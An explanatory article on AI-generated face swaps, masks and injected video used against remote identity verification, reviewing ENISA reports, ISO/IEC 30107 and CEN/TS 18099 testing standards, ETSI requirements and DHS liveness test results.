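# Presentation attacks using AI-generated faces against remote identity verification

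## How does remote identity verification check a face, and how can it be deceived?

Remote identity verification means checking over the internet that a person is who they claim to be. Usually the person films an identity document and their own face with a phone or webcam, and software, a human operator or both decide whether the two match. Banks use it to open accounts, and telecommunications companies, gambling sites, delivery platforms and public authorities use it too. It became more important during the COVID-19 pandemic, when appearing in person was difficult or unsafe. The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) calls the process remote identity proofing.

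The check relies on the face because a face image is the only biometric that travel documents must carry, and because phones and laptops come with cameras. Many European identity cards also hold fingerprints, but EU law reserves those for police and other authorised bodies. An impostor can forge the document, imitate the face, or do both. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera something false, such as a photo, a screen or a mask, to deceive the system. AI has added the face swap, a generated video that replaces one person's face with another's while keeping the first person's movements, in real time if needed.

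### From selfie to open account

ENISA's *Remote ID Proofing* (2021) divides the process into five steps. When an applicant opens a bank account at home, for example, the bank's app first explains the procedure, obtains consent and tests the camera. It then collects evidence, validates it, binds it to the applicant and issues a proof of identity. Someone who imitates a face is attacking the binding step. If the attack succeeds, the app links a genuine passport to the wrong person.

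The applicant lines up their face with an oval on the screen while the camera records. According to ENISA's *Remote Identity Proofing* (2022), some providers process a video of 100 or more frames, while others take usually two to four still images. A video gives the provider more material for detecting a fake, but it can require sending 100 to 1,000 times as much data. This is a problem where connections are slow or expensive, so some providers analyse the video on the phone and send only what they extract from it.

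The next step is liveness detection, which checks that a live person, not a copy of a face, is in front of the camera at that moment. The methods differ a good deal and are covered separately below.

Providers check the identity document separately. The applicant films both sides and tilts the card so that holograms change, while software reads the printed text and looks for signs of alteration. The variety of documents makes this hard. Some providers told ENISA that they accept more than 10,000 types, and many of the world's documents have weak security features or none. A more basic difficulty is that governments designed these documents for inspection by hand, and a phone camera cannot properly check raised print, microprint or a response to ultraviolet light, according to *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, a July 2025 paper on the EU's digital identity app by the French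 and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI.

Electronic passports and many newer identity cards allow a stronger check. Their chips hold the owner's data and photo, along with a digital signature from the issuing state. The phone reads the chip at close range, and the verifier checks the signature with the state's public key. This check fails if anyone has changed even one letter of the name or replaced the photo. A separate test detects copied chips.

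These checks establish that a state issued the document with this photo in it, but not who is holding the phone. The chip in a stolen passport still has a valid signature, and ENISA notes that the cryptography does not fully prove that the right living person has the device. Chip reading does prevent thieves from putting their own picture into the document, so they have to resemble or imitate the owner. ANSSI and BSI want chip reading to be the primary method wherever possible, though in 2025 some countries' laws still restricted it.

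If the face seems live and the document genuine, software compares the face with the document photo. One provider told ENISA that its software accepted the wrong person in 0.3% of comparisons, compared with 2 to 3% for human staff. Even 0.3% is ten times the 0.03% that a German government guideline allows. These rates describe errors between people who happen to look alike. A good copy of the right person's face should match the document photo, because it shows the same person. Face comparison therefore offers almost no protection against a faithful imitation, and detecting one depends almost entirely on the liveness check and whatever supports it.

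Some services let software decide alone. Others call in an operator when the software is unsure, or have an operator review every case. People can notice things beyond whether two faces match, such as an applicant who seems to be under threat. Some frauds use real faces. ENISA describes one at a car dealership in the United States, where live customers apparently posed with their real documents as part of a supposed store procedure and unknowingly opened cryptocurrency accounts. The sign of fraud was abnormal traffic from a single place.

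### Active and passive liveness detection

In active liveness detection, the applicant follows instructions to nod, blink, turn the head, read out random words or follow a moving object with the eyes. The software or an operator then checks that the response matches the request. Because the requests are unpredictable, a video recorded in advance cannot contain the right response unless there are so few possible requests that an attacker can prepare for all of them.

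Passive liveness detection requires nothing of the applicant beyond looking into the camera. The software uses physical properties of a living face instead.

- **Texture.** Skin differs in its fine surface structure from paper, glass and silicone. In ENISA's *Remote ID Proofing Good Practices* (2024) the agency judges that texture analysis generally catches photos and replayed video at little computing cost, but not high-quality masks.
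- **Depth.** As a real face approaches the lens, the nose grows faster in the image than the ears do, since it is nearer. A flat picture grows evenly. From several frames of an ordinary camera, software can reconstruct the shape of the face. Infrared and laser sensors measure it directly, but in 2022 too few devices had them.
- **Reflected light.** The phone's screen flashes a random series of colours, and the same colours should appear on the applicant's face and surroundings. Some of the specialists whom ENISA consulted in 2022 claimed that a generated face can reproduce the tints fast enough to pass.
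- **Pulse.** Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the skin and with it the amount of light that the skin absorbs. The resulting change of colour is too small for the eye, but software can recover the rhythm from a video. A mask covers the skin and usually shows no such rhythm, and recreating it in a synthetic video is not trivial.

Many of the providers that ENISA interviewed believed that active checks make fraud harder and more expensive. Active checks also irritate honest users, some of whom give up, and can exclude people with disabilities. Passive checks are more comfortable but may do less against replayed and generated video. These views come mostly from companies that sell one approach or the other, and ENISA asked for more laboratory evaluation to verify such claims. In practice, many services combine the two. Whatever the mix, a stricter setting lowers the share of attacks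 that pass (APCER in the testing standards) but tends to raise the share of genuine users whom the system mistakes for attackers (BPCER).

### ENISA's four types of attack

In a photo attack, the attacker shows the camera a still image of a face, either printed or on a screen. The image is flat, its shadows do not move, and its texture and brightness differ from those of skin, so most providers of liveness software could detect simple photo attacks consistently when ENISA reviewed them in 2022. Paper masks with eye holes are harder to detect because the attacker's own eyes blink behind them, and ENISA warned that they fool even some fairly advanced systems. Software used to recognise screens by their visible pixels, but the pixels of a modern high-resolution screen can be too fine for the camera to capture, so providers have had to check for depth and for glare from the glass.

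Video replay adds movement. The recorded person blinked and smiled, so a check that only looks for signs of life may find them. A system can detect the attack from the screen, if there is one in front of the lens, or from the recorded person's inability to react to a new instruction. The attacker also needs suitable footage of a particular victim, and ENISA considered the method impractical without it.

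A three-dimensional mask adds depth, and the wearer's own eyes move behind it and can follow an object on request. It can still be detected because silicone and resin do not stretch, reflect light or change colour with the pulse as skin does. In 2022 a ready-made realistic mask of no particular person cost about €3,000, and a good likeness of a chosen victim required detailed measurements that few people would give to a stranger. Human reviewers do not always identify masks correctly. At a workshop in July 2021, ENISA showed the audience 11 images in a mask test and received 143 responses, with an average of three mistakes.

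Deepfakes, the fourth type, are synthetic images or video of a real person made with machine learning. ENISA could have counted them as a kind of video replay but treated them separately because of their growing importance. The main difference is that an attacker using a real-time face swap can respond to instructions. When asked to turn their head, the attacker does so and the victim's face turns with it. Random requests, which defeat a recording, are therefore much less effective against a real-time face swap.

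Most signs of a deepfake are in the picture itself, such as a difference in sharpness between the face and its surroundings, badly drawn eyes or teeth, and distortion when the head moves quickly or a hand passes in front of the face. ENISA's list of these errors is best read as a record of what generators got wrong in 2022, and a defence that depends on them needs constant updating. At that time, a convincing real-time face swap still took a lot of computing power, and most methods needed hours of training on pictures of the victim. ENISA expected both obstacles to shrink.

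### In front of the lens or behind it

An attacker can get the same face swap to the bank in two ways. One is to play it on a screen and point the phone's camera at the screen. This is a presentation attack in the strict sense used by the international standard ISO/IEC 30107, because the attacker presents something to the capture device. The other is an injection attack, in which the attacker replaces the camera's data with the generated video, so nothing false appears in front of the lens. Attackers often do this with a virtual camera, which is software that an application treats as a camera but that delivers video from another source. Virtual cameras also have ordinary uses, so having one on a computer does not prove fraud.

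The attack route determines which clues are available to the defender. A face swap shown on a display comes with glare, a flat surface and the optical effects of filming a screen, all of which injection removes. Presentation attack detection (PAD), the automatic detection of presentation attacks, was largely a search for false objects, and injection doesn't involve one. ENISA regards parts of PAD as useful against injection too, because errors in the generated face may still be visible. But an attacker can also inject an old, genuine recording of the victim, which contains no synthesis errors or traces of a screen. The defender must then rely on the unpredictability of the instructions and on evidence about where the video came from.

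The last kind of evidence comes from the device and the connection. A dedicated app can check whether it is running on a real phone or on a computer that emulates one, whether someone has tampered with the app, and whether the motion sensors agree with the movement in the video. A perfectly constant frame rate is also suspicious, because the frame rate of a live stream fluctuates slightly. ENISA describes research into securing the path between the camera and the app, so that the verifier can tell an authentic image from a substitute. All these measures are vulnerable because the phone belongs to the applicant, and a dishonest applicant with enough skill can interfere with the software meant to check it. ENISA therefore recommends several layers of control, on the phone and on the provider's servers.

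Writers have not always distinguished presentation attacks from injection attacks. ENISA's 2022 report covers face presentation attacks and includes deepfakes among them, while noting that a deepfake may also be injected. The word "deepfake" describes what the attacker made, not how the attacker delivered it. A provider's success against deepfakes shown on a screen is no evidence of success against injected ones.

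### ENISA's reports, 2021 to 2024

For its March 2021 report, ENISA surveyed supervisory authorities, auditors, banks, identity providers, data protection authorities and trust service providers (companies that issue, for example, certificates for electronic signatures), and received 80 answers. Of the 30 trust service providers that replied, 23 already verified identities remotely. The most common method was a video call with an operator, used by 11 providers, while only four relied on automatic comparison of a selfie with a document picture. Besides fake faces, the threats ENISA considered included stolen and forged documents, bribed operators, phishing and the reuse of intercepted recordings. The agency recommended combining methods with different weaknesses and giving providers access to registers of lost and stolen documents.

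The report of January 2022, which ENISA updated that June, concentrated on the face. It sorted defences into five groups:

| Group of controls | Examples |
|---|---|
| Environmental | minimum video quality and lighting, a dedicated app, checks of location and network data |
| Identity document | chip reading, holograms, lookups in registers of stolen documents |
| Presentation attack detection | texture, depth, pulse, random movements |
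| Organisational | staff training, adherence to standards, rewards for people who find a way through |
| Process | regular test attacks, unpredictable questions, secure records of each session |

Injection had no group of its own, although ENISA reported that market players already saw video injection as the most promising attack method. The dedicated app, listed under the environmental controls, offered some protection against injection.

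The 2022 report also includes a survey of 22 people or organisations: nine technology providers, eight organisations that use remote verification and five researchers. Deepfakes were the most worrying future attack for 62% of the users and 60% of the researchers, or about five of eight and three of five. Asked about current attacks, three users named masks as the most effective and two named deepfakes, while the researchers considered cheap photo and replay attacks the most frequent and the most likely to succeed. ENISA warned that such a small sample may not be representative. At its July 2021 workshop, panellists described most attacks at the time as low-tech and said that about 80% were aimed at identity documents. ENISA concluded from the workshop exercises that deepfakes were "probably overrated", because good ones still suffered from distortion.

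That judgement did not last, and in its March 2024 report ENISA described a significant surge in digital injection attacks since mid-2022. The surge does not by itself show how many attacks succeeded. Stakeholders surveyed for the report ranked deepfake presentation and deepfake injection as the two biometric attacks hardest to mitigate. The ranking reflects what specialists feared and found difficult, and nobody had measured the attacks against one another under equal conditions.

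The 2024 report covered injection in a separate section with its own set of controls, and described a "radical shift", with deepfake injection now the predominant type of attack. The best-known figure behind this claim, that injection attacks were about five times as frequent as presentation attacks in 2022, comes from iProov, a company that sells face verification and contributed to ENISA's study. iProov counted what its own monitoring centre observed, so the ratio depends on its customers and on what its software can recognise. The figure is reasonable evidence that injection had become a regular occurrence, but weak evidence for the exact ratio elsewhere. Attackers also still used forged and stolen documents. In some EU member states, according to the same report, roughly nine out of ten spoofing attempts involved the identity document.

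ENISA did not settle what role human operators should play. Most of the supervisory authorities it interviewed considered unattended automatic checks insufficient for high-risk uses and wanted an operator involved. But ENISA expected operators to find synthetic faces increasingly hard to recognise, and suggested shifting human effort towards discovering new kinds of attack. It also estimated that validating the candidate defences against injection attacks would take more than five years of research.

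## What do the testing standards measure, and what do they leave out?

The main international reference for testing liveness detection is ISO/IEC 30107, a four-part series from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) defines the vocabulary and maps the points where someone can attack a biometric system. Part 2 specifies data formats for recording a system's detection method and result. Part 3 covers testing and reporting, and laboratories use it to certify liveness products. Part 4 applies to mobile devices that recognise their user on the device itself, such as a phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it.

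The second editions of parts 1 and 3 date from 2023. The revision of part 1 mainly aligned its definitions with those in the other parts, while ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) added a measure for whole systems, RIAPAR, which is described below. Under the standard, liveness detection is one form of PAD. PAD cannot determine a person's intent, so it may not distinguish a genuine customer who holds the phone in an unexpected way from an attacker.

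### The four error rates

Part 3 defines the two error rates of a liveness check as follows:

APCER = attacks of one type that the system classifies as genuine ÷ all attacks of that type

BPCER = genuine presentations that the system classifies as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations

A "type" here is a set of instruments made by the same method from different people's faces, which is narrower than ENISA's categories of photos, replays, masks and deepfakes. Silicone masks made by one process and resin masks made by another are two types, each with its own APCER. APCER and BPCER are only informative together and at the same setting, since software that rejected everybody would have an APCER of 0% and a BPCER of 100%.

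Neither rate includes the face comparison that follows the liveness check. Part 3 measures the whole system with the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attacks of one type that get through both liveness detection and face comparison. Crude masks may pass the liveness check but fail the comparison because they don't resemble the victim, which makes the IAPAR lower than the APCER. For faithful face swaps, the two rates should be almost equal, because the comparison stops very few of them.

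The relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR) adds the false rejection rate, the share of genuine users whom the whole system turns away:

RIAPAR = IAPAR + false rejection rate

*A new metric now mandatory for PAD product certification*, an article by the liveness vendor ID R&D, gives an example with 10,000 genuine attempts and 1,000 attacks. The liveness check rejects 420 genuine attempts and accepts four attacks, for a BPCER of 4.2% and an APCER of 0.4%. Face comparison then rejects five more genuine attempts and one of the four remaining attacks. Three attacks succeed, so the IAPAR is 0.3%. In total, the system rejects 425 genuine attempts, or 4.25%. Adding the IAPAR to that rate gives a RIAPAR of 4.55%.

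The new measure makes it harder for a vendor to get a perfect security score by choosing a setting that no customer would tolerate. But because it is a plain sum, it gives accepted attacks and rejected genuine users equal weight. A system that accepted 4% of attacks and rejected 0.55% of genuine users would also have a RIAPAR of 4.55%, and few banks would consider the two equally good. ID R&D has a commercial reason to welcome the measure, because it sells passive liveness detection, which it argues rejects fewer genuine users.

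### Why each type of attack needs its own rate

Suppose a laboratory makes 100 attacks each with printed photos, replayed videos and masks, and none of the photos, two of the videos and 30 of the masks pass. The APCERs are 0%, 2% and 30%. Pooling all the attacks gives 32 successes in 300, or 10.7%, which doesn't match the rate for any of the three types. An attacker who knows the product's weakness will use a mask and succeed about three times in ten. In five independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 83%.

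The pooled rate also depends on how many attacks of each type the laboratory chose to make. If the laboratory had tried 800 prints instead of 100 and none had passed, the same product would have a pooled rate of 3.2%.

ISO/IEC give a similar example in part 3. One system detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, or 90% overall, while another detects 85% of each type. In a security analysis the first system is worse, because anyone who discovers the tenth type can get in every time. That system would be the better choice only if something else kept attackers from using the tenth type. Part 3 therefore also defines a summary figure based on the most successful attack type among those that need a given level of skill, knowledge and resources.

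A product that stops every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. One that lets through 3% of prints has about a 5% chance of stopping 100 in a row (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048), so zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 3%. To lower that limit to 1%, the laboratory needs about 300 attempts without a success. This calculation assumes independent attempts, and 100 attempts with the same mask are far from independent. The uncertainty therefore depends on how many different masks the laboratory made and how many people's faces it copied.

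Running more attempts does not make the attacks in a test representative. A laboratory testing face comparison can recruit people who represent the expected users, but nobody can draw a representative sample of every attack someone might invent. For fingerprints, ISO/IEC estimate that existing materials alone could yield tens of thousands of types of fake. Even a test with hundreds of thousands of presentations would not predict the error rate for the next set of materials. The same is true of face swaps from a generator built after the test.

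### What a "30107-compliant" label establishes

At best, the label means that someone tested a product by the methods of part 3 and reported the results in its terms. Part 3 defines terms and specifies how to measure and report performance, but setting a maximum error rate is not one of its purposes. In principle, a laboratory can follow it fully and find that a product misses most masks. Any pass mark has to come from a certification scheme, a regulator or the customer.

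The numbered test levels in vendors' advertising don't come from part 3 either. Its own "levels of evaluation" describe whether the laboratory tests the liveness software, the capture equipment or the whole system. The vendor ID R&D says that Level 1 at iBeta, an American testing laboratory, covers photos and video, and that Level 2 includes three-dimensional masks. It called Level 2 the highest, but by 2026 iBeta was also referring to a Level 3 for PAD. A buyer who sees a level on a certificate needs to ask the laboratory which attacks that level covered at the time of the test.

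Two laboratories can also get different results from the same product, because results depend on the tester's skill and on how well the instruments are made. Part 3 warns that error rates from similar tests may not be comparable, and that another laboratory may not be able to reproduce them. Even slight changes to the hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless, which is a serious limitation for phone apps that developers update often.

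The largest omission, which is deliberate, is any attack other than presenting something to a properly working sensor. ISO and IEC distinguish nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system, and the 30107 series covers only the first. Part 1 excludes protecting the sensor from replacement and protecting its connection to the rest of the system. A product can therefore detect every print, screen and mask in a 30107 test and still accept injected video.

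### Testing for injected video

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) addressed this gap in November 2024 with the technical specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, after work that began in September 2021. The specification covers injection, the second of the nine points, but excludes presentation attack testing, so a service needs both kinds of test.

CEN separates the injection method, which is how the attacker gets false data into the system, from the injection attack instrument, which is the false data itself. An attack type is a combination of the two, such as a face swap delivered through a virtual camera.

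Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, divides defences in the same way. Protection against camera tampering and analysis of session data are listed as defences against the method, and random instructions and detection of image errors as defences against the material. Carta edited the CEN specification and runs a laboratory that sells such tests.

ISO and IEC are turning the European text into an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. The first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), shows how such an evaluation would work, though its details may differ from CEN's and may still change. The evaluators begin with a document that lists the threats and the product's defences. They then test whether they can inject anything at all. If no method works in the time available, they need not create any false faces. If one works,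 they try different kinds of material, starting with the simplest. An attack counts as a vulnerability once it succeeds and the evaluators reproduce it at least once.

| Level in the 2025 draft | Minimum injection methods | Minimum kinds of injected material | Working time | Attacks the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | none | none | developer's own assessment, or 2–3 days at a laboratory | up to 19 points |
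| Substantial | 2 | 10 | 25 person-days | up to 39 points |
| High | 3 | 15 | at least 30 person-days | also those with 40 points or more, unless impractical |

The points measure how difficult an attack is. Evaluators score the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment, access to the product, access to the victim's biometric data and degree of human supervision involved, once for developing the attack and once for repeating it. Suppose an expert spends three weeks developing an attack with some specialised equipment, public information and photos from the victim's social media. The time adds 6 points, the expertise 5 and the equipment 2. The photos add none, because the draft treats a face as easy to obtain. If a moderately skilled person can then repeat the attack within a day using ordinary equipment, that adds another 3 points for time and 2 for expertise. The total is 18, and a product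 that lets this attack through fails at both Substantial and High.

A product can pass at Substantial even if evaluators got in with a High-rated attack, because attacks that score above the ceiling don't count against it. The draft calls such an attack a residual risk. An attack's score can also fall as tools improve. If new software lets an amateur do in an afternoon what used to take an expert several weeks, an attack that was a residual risk may become one that the certified product ought to stop.

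The result is a pass or a fail, with no equivalent of APCER for injected video. Andrew Hughes of the face verification company FaceTec, who sits on the ISO committee, explained in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* that biometrics specialists estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, while information security specialists ask whether they got in. A pass-or-fail result suits injection because an attacker who has found a working method can repeat it at scale. But a bank can't use that result to estimate how many attacks will succeed.

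The draft still requires an error rate for genuine users. Testing must include at least 300 legitimate transactions, and the share of users wrongly rejected must match what the developer stated in advance. The recommended maximum is 15%, which would allow the system to reject 45 of the 300. That limit is lenient for a service that wants to keep its customers.

ISO/IEC 25456 was still unfinished in mid-2026, and the committee planned to publish it in 2027. ISO/IEC's catalogue listed it as a working draft in June, and in July Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reported that experts were still discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every evaluation should cover. The trade publication called CEN/TS 18099 the only operational specification of its kind. A separate project, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric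 deepfake attack detection*, would establish how to test software that recognises generated biometric data, but in June 2026 it was still only an approved work item.

iBeta began testing against the CEN specification in June 2026, at levels up to High, without waiting for the ISO version, according to a sponsored article, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). David Yambay, the laboratory's assistant director, called the European specification a "stopgap measure" and expected the ISO version to be more rigorous. iBeta credits a product for stopping an attack by any means, even if the product's dedicated injection detection missed the attack. A pass therefore applies to the whole configuration tested, and a customer who installs only the detection software may not get the same protection.

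### What European identity providers have to do

Standards are voluntary until a law or contract makes them binding. In the EU, they become binding through TS 119 461, a specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Version 2.1.1, *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2025), applies to trust service providers and to the specialists who check identities for them. It does not formally cover other uses, such as ordinary bank onboarding.

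Under the specification, a provider that films an applicant's face must detect presentation attacks, generated or manipulated faces, and injected video. It must not accept a recording the applicant made earlier. It must also limit retries, which matters for the mask in the example above. If software compares the faces, the comparison and decision must take place in an environment the provider controls.

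Accredited laboratories must evaluate the defences before the end of 2026 and again at least every two years. For injection attacks, providers offering ETSI's Baseline level of identity proofing must meet the Substantial level of CEN/TS 18099, and those offering the stricter Extended level must meet the High level. For presentation attacks, ETSI refers to ISO/IEC 19989-3, a standard on security evaluation by outside laboratories. Providers must also test their error rates regularly according to ISO/IEC 30107-3.

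ETSI does not set a maximum APCER, reasoning that technology improves quickly and a fixed limit would soon be out of date. Instead, each provider publishes its own goals for APCER and BPCER, which must at least match industry best practice, and updates them as threats change. Providers must meet their APCER goal, but meeting the BPCER goal is only recommended. The disadvantage is that an auditor has to decide what best practice is, using test results that, as part 3 warns, may not be comparable.

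The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) gives the specification legal force for some services. From 19 August 2027, version 2.1.1, with some changes, will be the EU's reference standard for checking the identity of people who receive qualified certificates or qualified electronic attestations, which have special status under EU law. Providers that remotely enrol users of the EU's digital identity wallets will need injection testing at the High level, according to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*, which describes rules that the EU adopted in April 2026.

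The French and German agencies ANSSI and BSI doubted that the tests were ready for this role. In passages quoted in Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet onboarding can't wait for biometrics security standards completion*, they objected that the requirements' wording leaves auditors room for interpretation. They found the ETSI specification too abstract and wanted more technical detail in CEN/TS 18099. The test specifications that ETSI relies on were also not widely available or harmonised across Europe, so a pass might not mean the same thing in every country.

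## How well do the defences work in tests?

The US Department of Homeland Security runs the most detailed public tests of commercial liveness products, at the Maryland Test Facility. The tests measure how many attacks each product accepts and how many genuine users it rejects. The results published so far cover only presentation attacks. The evidence on injected video comes from much smaller studies by universities and companies.

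### The 2024 demonstration

DHS first tested liveness detection in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD). Six active and 15 passive systems took part, and testers carried out more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. For attacks with screens and printouts, the simplest kind, the median acceptance rate was 2%, but one system accepted 88%.

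Active systems had more trouble with genuine users than passive systems did. DHS wanted a BPCER (the share of genuine users wrongly classified as attacks) below 3%. Nine of the 15 passive systems met that benchmark, but no active system did. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reported that the active systems' rates ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%. The active systems' error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people.

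However, the passive systems had an easier task. They analysed well-lit pictures that volunteers had taken earlier under staff supervision, as Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. An active system had to guide each volunteer through the whole process.

### The 2025 rally

DHS followed up with the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) in 2025, and the liveness results were published in March 2026. The rally tested six active and 12 passive systems with 645 volunteers and three phone models. Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, describes three classes of attack. Class A covers cheap attacks such as printouts and screen replays, Class B includes masks and cut-out photos, and Class C requires specialised hardware or more money.

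For each measure, DHS set a threshold and a stricter goal. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 passive systems met the threshold for APCER, the share of attacks wrongly accepted. Paravision says the next-best passive system's rate was roughly 14%, about eight times higher than the best. Of the six active systems, two met the threshold and another met the goal. Passive systems did better on BPCER, the share of genuine users wrongly rejected. Eight of them met at least the threshold, compared with two active systems.

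DHS publishes the results under code names, but some vendors have identified their own entries. PAD-P9 comes from Paravision, PAD-A5 from Idemia Public Security and PAD-A2 from Identy.io.

| System | Category | APCER | BPCER | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-P9 | passive | 1.7% | under 0.5% | met all |
| PAD-A5 | active | 3.3% | 4.8% | met all |
| PAD-A2 | active | 0% | about 6% | missed the 5% limit for BPCER |

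Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* confirmed that PAD-A2 had the lowest APCER of all 18 systems. Its BPCER was 3.4% on Android phones and about 6% on iPhones, according to the vendor's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). Each vendor submitted a fixed configuration, so the table shows each product at only one setting. With a slightly more lenient setting, PAD-A2 might have met the BPCER threshold but accepted a few attacks.

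The word "active" is also misleading, because Identy.io's product requires no gestures. RIVR tested active systems with real people and each product's own capture process, whereas passive systems received previously captured images. The active group's better record against attacks may therefore be due as much to control over the camera as to instructions to the user.

Paravision presented its result as a sign that passive liveness detection is no longer the weaker option. Its own product supports that, but the other 11 passive systems all missed the security threshold. The company also compared its time of 2.3 seconds with the best active system's 23 seconds. Paravision's time covers only the software's analysis of an image, while the active system's covers a complete session with a user.

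The published APCERs are worst-case figures by design. Incode, a vendor that entered both categories, says DHS reports the rate for the most successful subtype of attack, not an average.

Some vendors did much better in certification tests than in RIVR. Incode's passive system had the second-lowest APCER in its category in RIVR but missed the threshold. Incode says the system achieved 0% APCER and 0% BPCER in iBeta's Level 3 test two to three months later. It had updated the software in the meantime, so the results don't contradict each other. Identy.io had a 0% BPCER in iBeta's earlier Level 1 and 2 tests, well below its rates in RIVR.

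### What these error rates would mean for a bank

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 1,000 are attacks. With PAD-P9's error rates, it would let 17 attacks through and reject fewer than 495 of the 99,000 genuine applicants. With PAD-A5's, it would let 33 attacks through and reject about 4,750 genuine applicants. The counts of successful attacks are a worst case for the attacks DHS tested, calculated as if every attacker used the subtype that works best. Attacks that DHS did not test could succeed more often.

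The bank's staff would also have to review the rejected applications. At PAD-P9's rates, about two-thirds or more of these would be attacks. At PAD-A5's, only about one in six would be, so reviewers would spend most of their time on genuine applicants. If attacks were rarer, at one application in 1,000, PAD-A5 would reject about 50 genuine applicants for every attack it stopped.

Offering a second attempt helps both genuine applicants and attackers. If attempts were independent, letting everyone try PAD-A5 twice would reduce the number of rejected genuine applicants from about 4,750 to about 230, but would raise the number of successful attacks from 33 to 65. In practice, the benefit to genuine applicants would be smaller, because someone who fails with an old phone or in a dark room will often fail again.

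The ETSI specification's limit on retries matters because an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once grows with each attempt. At an APCER of 1.7%, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.983^*n*, which is 5% after three attempts and about 50% after 40. Real attempts are not independent, because a mask that fails once may fail every time, or the attacker may learn from each rejection. A limit for each claimed identity does little against an attacker with many stolen identities.

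### Poor light and unaided selfies

Systems can reject many more genuine users outside good test conditions. In September 2024, Howard and colleagues at DHS and the contractor SAIC collected selfies from 634 volunteers on three phones. They ran the selfies through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject about 1% of genuine users.

Seven of the nine systems kept their BPCER below 3% on every phone in office light with staff helping. Four did so when volunteers followed on-screen instructions by themselves, and only one did in very dim light with staff helping. One system had a BPCER of almost zero in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66% of the genuine selfies from the iPhone and 4% of those from the Samsung phone.

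Howard and colleagues estimated that a system with a BPCER of 1.4% in office light would reach 2.8% with unaided selfies and 5.4% in dim light. The unaided selfies also differed in the colour of the light and in how software cropped the face, so the absence of staff may not explain the whole increase. The study did not test attacks under these conditions, but a provider that relaxes its settings to keep customers in badly lit rooms should expect to accept more of them.

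### Live face swaps through a virtual camera

None of these results apply to injected video. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026), from Brno University of Technology, reports a small experiment on real-time face swaps delivered that way. It analysed 108 sessions with six volunteers. In 36 sessions, the volunteers appeared as themselves. In the other 72, one of two face-swap programs gave them someone else's face, and a virtual camera delivered the video to the verifier. The volunteers impersonated 24 people. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed five to nine random actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face with a hand.

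A live face swap copies the attacker's movements, so following the instructions is weak evidence that the face is real. The researchers discarded sessions in which someone ran out of time, so the attacker had completed the requested actions in all 72 remaining attacks, and a check of movement alone would have accepted them all. Gestures are still useful because they force the face-swap program to generate difficult images, which a separate detector can check for errors.

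The researchers used an existing detector that had not been trained on either program. They measured its performance with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine session. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still, so the detector gave the genuine session the higher score in about 12 pairs out of 100. During the random gestures, the AUC was 0.988, and the detector made this mistake in about 1 pair out of 100.

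Part of that improvement may come from having more footage. The detector had only one short segment of the person holding still but several gestures to average, and averaging reduces random errors. The experiment did not include a longer segment of holding still for comparison. Individual kinds of gesture helped less. Head movements raised the AUC from 0.847 to 0.927 against one program and from 0.910 to 0.943 against the other, but with only six people, these differences could be due to chance. Facial expressions made no clear difference.

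Covering the face reduced the AUC against one program from 0.910 to 0.840. The researchers had turned on that program's feature for handling objects in front of the face, which may have left fewer visible errors, but they did not repeat the test with it off. Against the other program, the same gesture raised the AUC from 0.847 to 0.882. Earlier research had found covering the face effective against older face-swap software. Providers therefore need to retest the instructions they give users as the software changes.

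Attackers also took longer to satisfy requests. The median time was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions and 3.6 or 4.0 seconds in attacks, depending on the program. Response time alone distinguished attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.732. The delay includes the time needed to generate and deliver the video, so faster equipment might shorten it.

The complete system, which combined the detector with other checks, accepted two of 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). Even if the sessions were independent, the true APCER could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to almost 10%, and having only six volunteers makes it more uncertain still. The results also exclude discarded sessions in which people ran out of time. A real service would reject those people, which would tend to lower the APCER and raise the BPCER.

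### Checks that do not examine the face

A perfect face swap would leave no errors in the picture, so researchers have also looked for evidence outside it. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025), from the Kazakh company Verigram, describes software trained to distinguish real cameras from virtual ones by how they respond when the service asks them to change settings, such as frame rate, during a browser session. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust, whereas a virtual one may respond faster or report a change it has not made.

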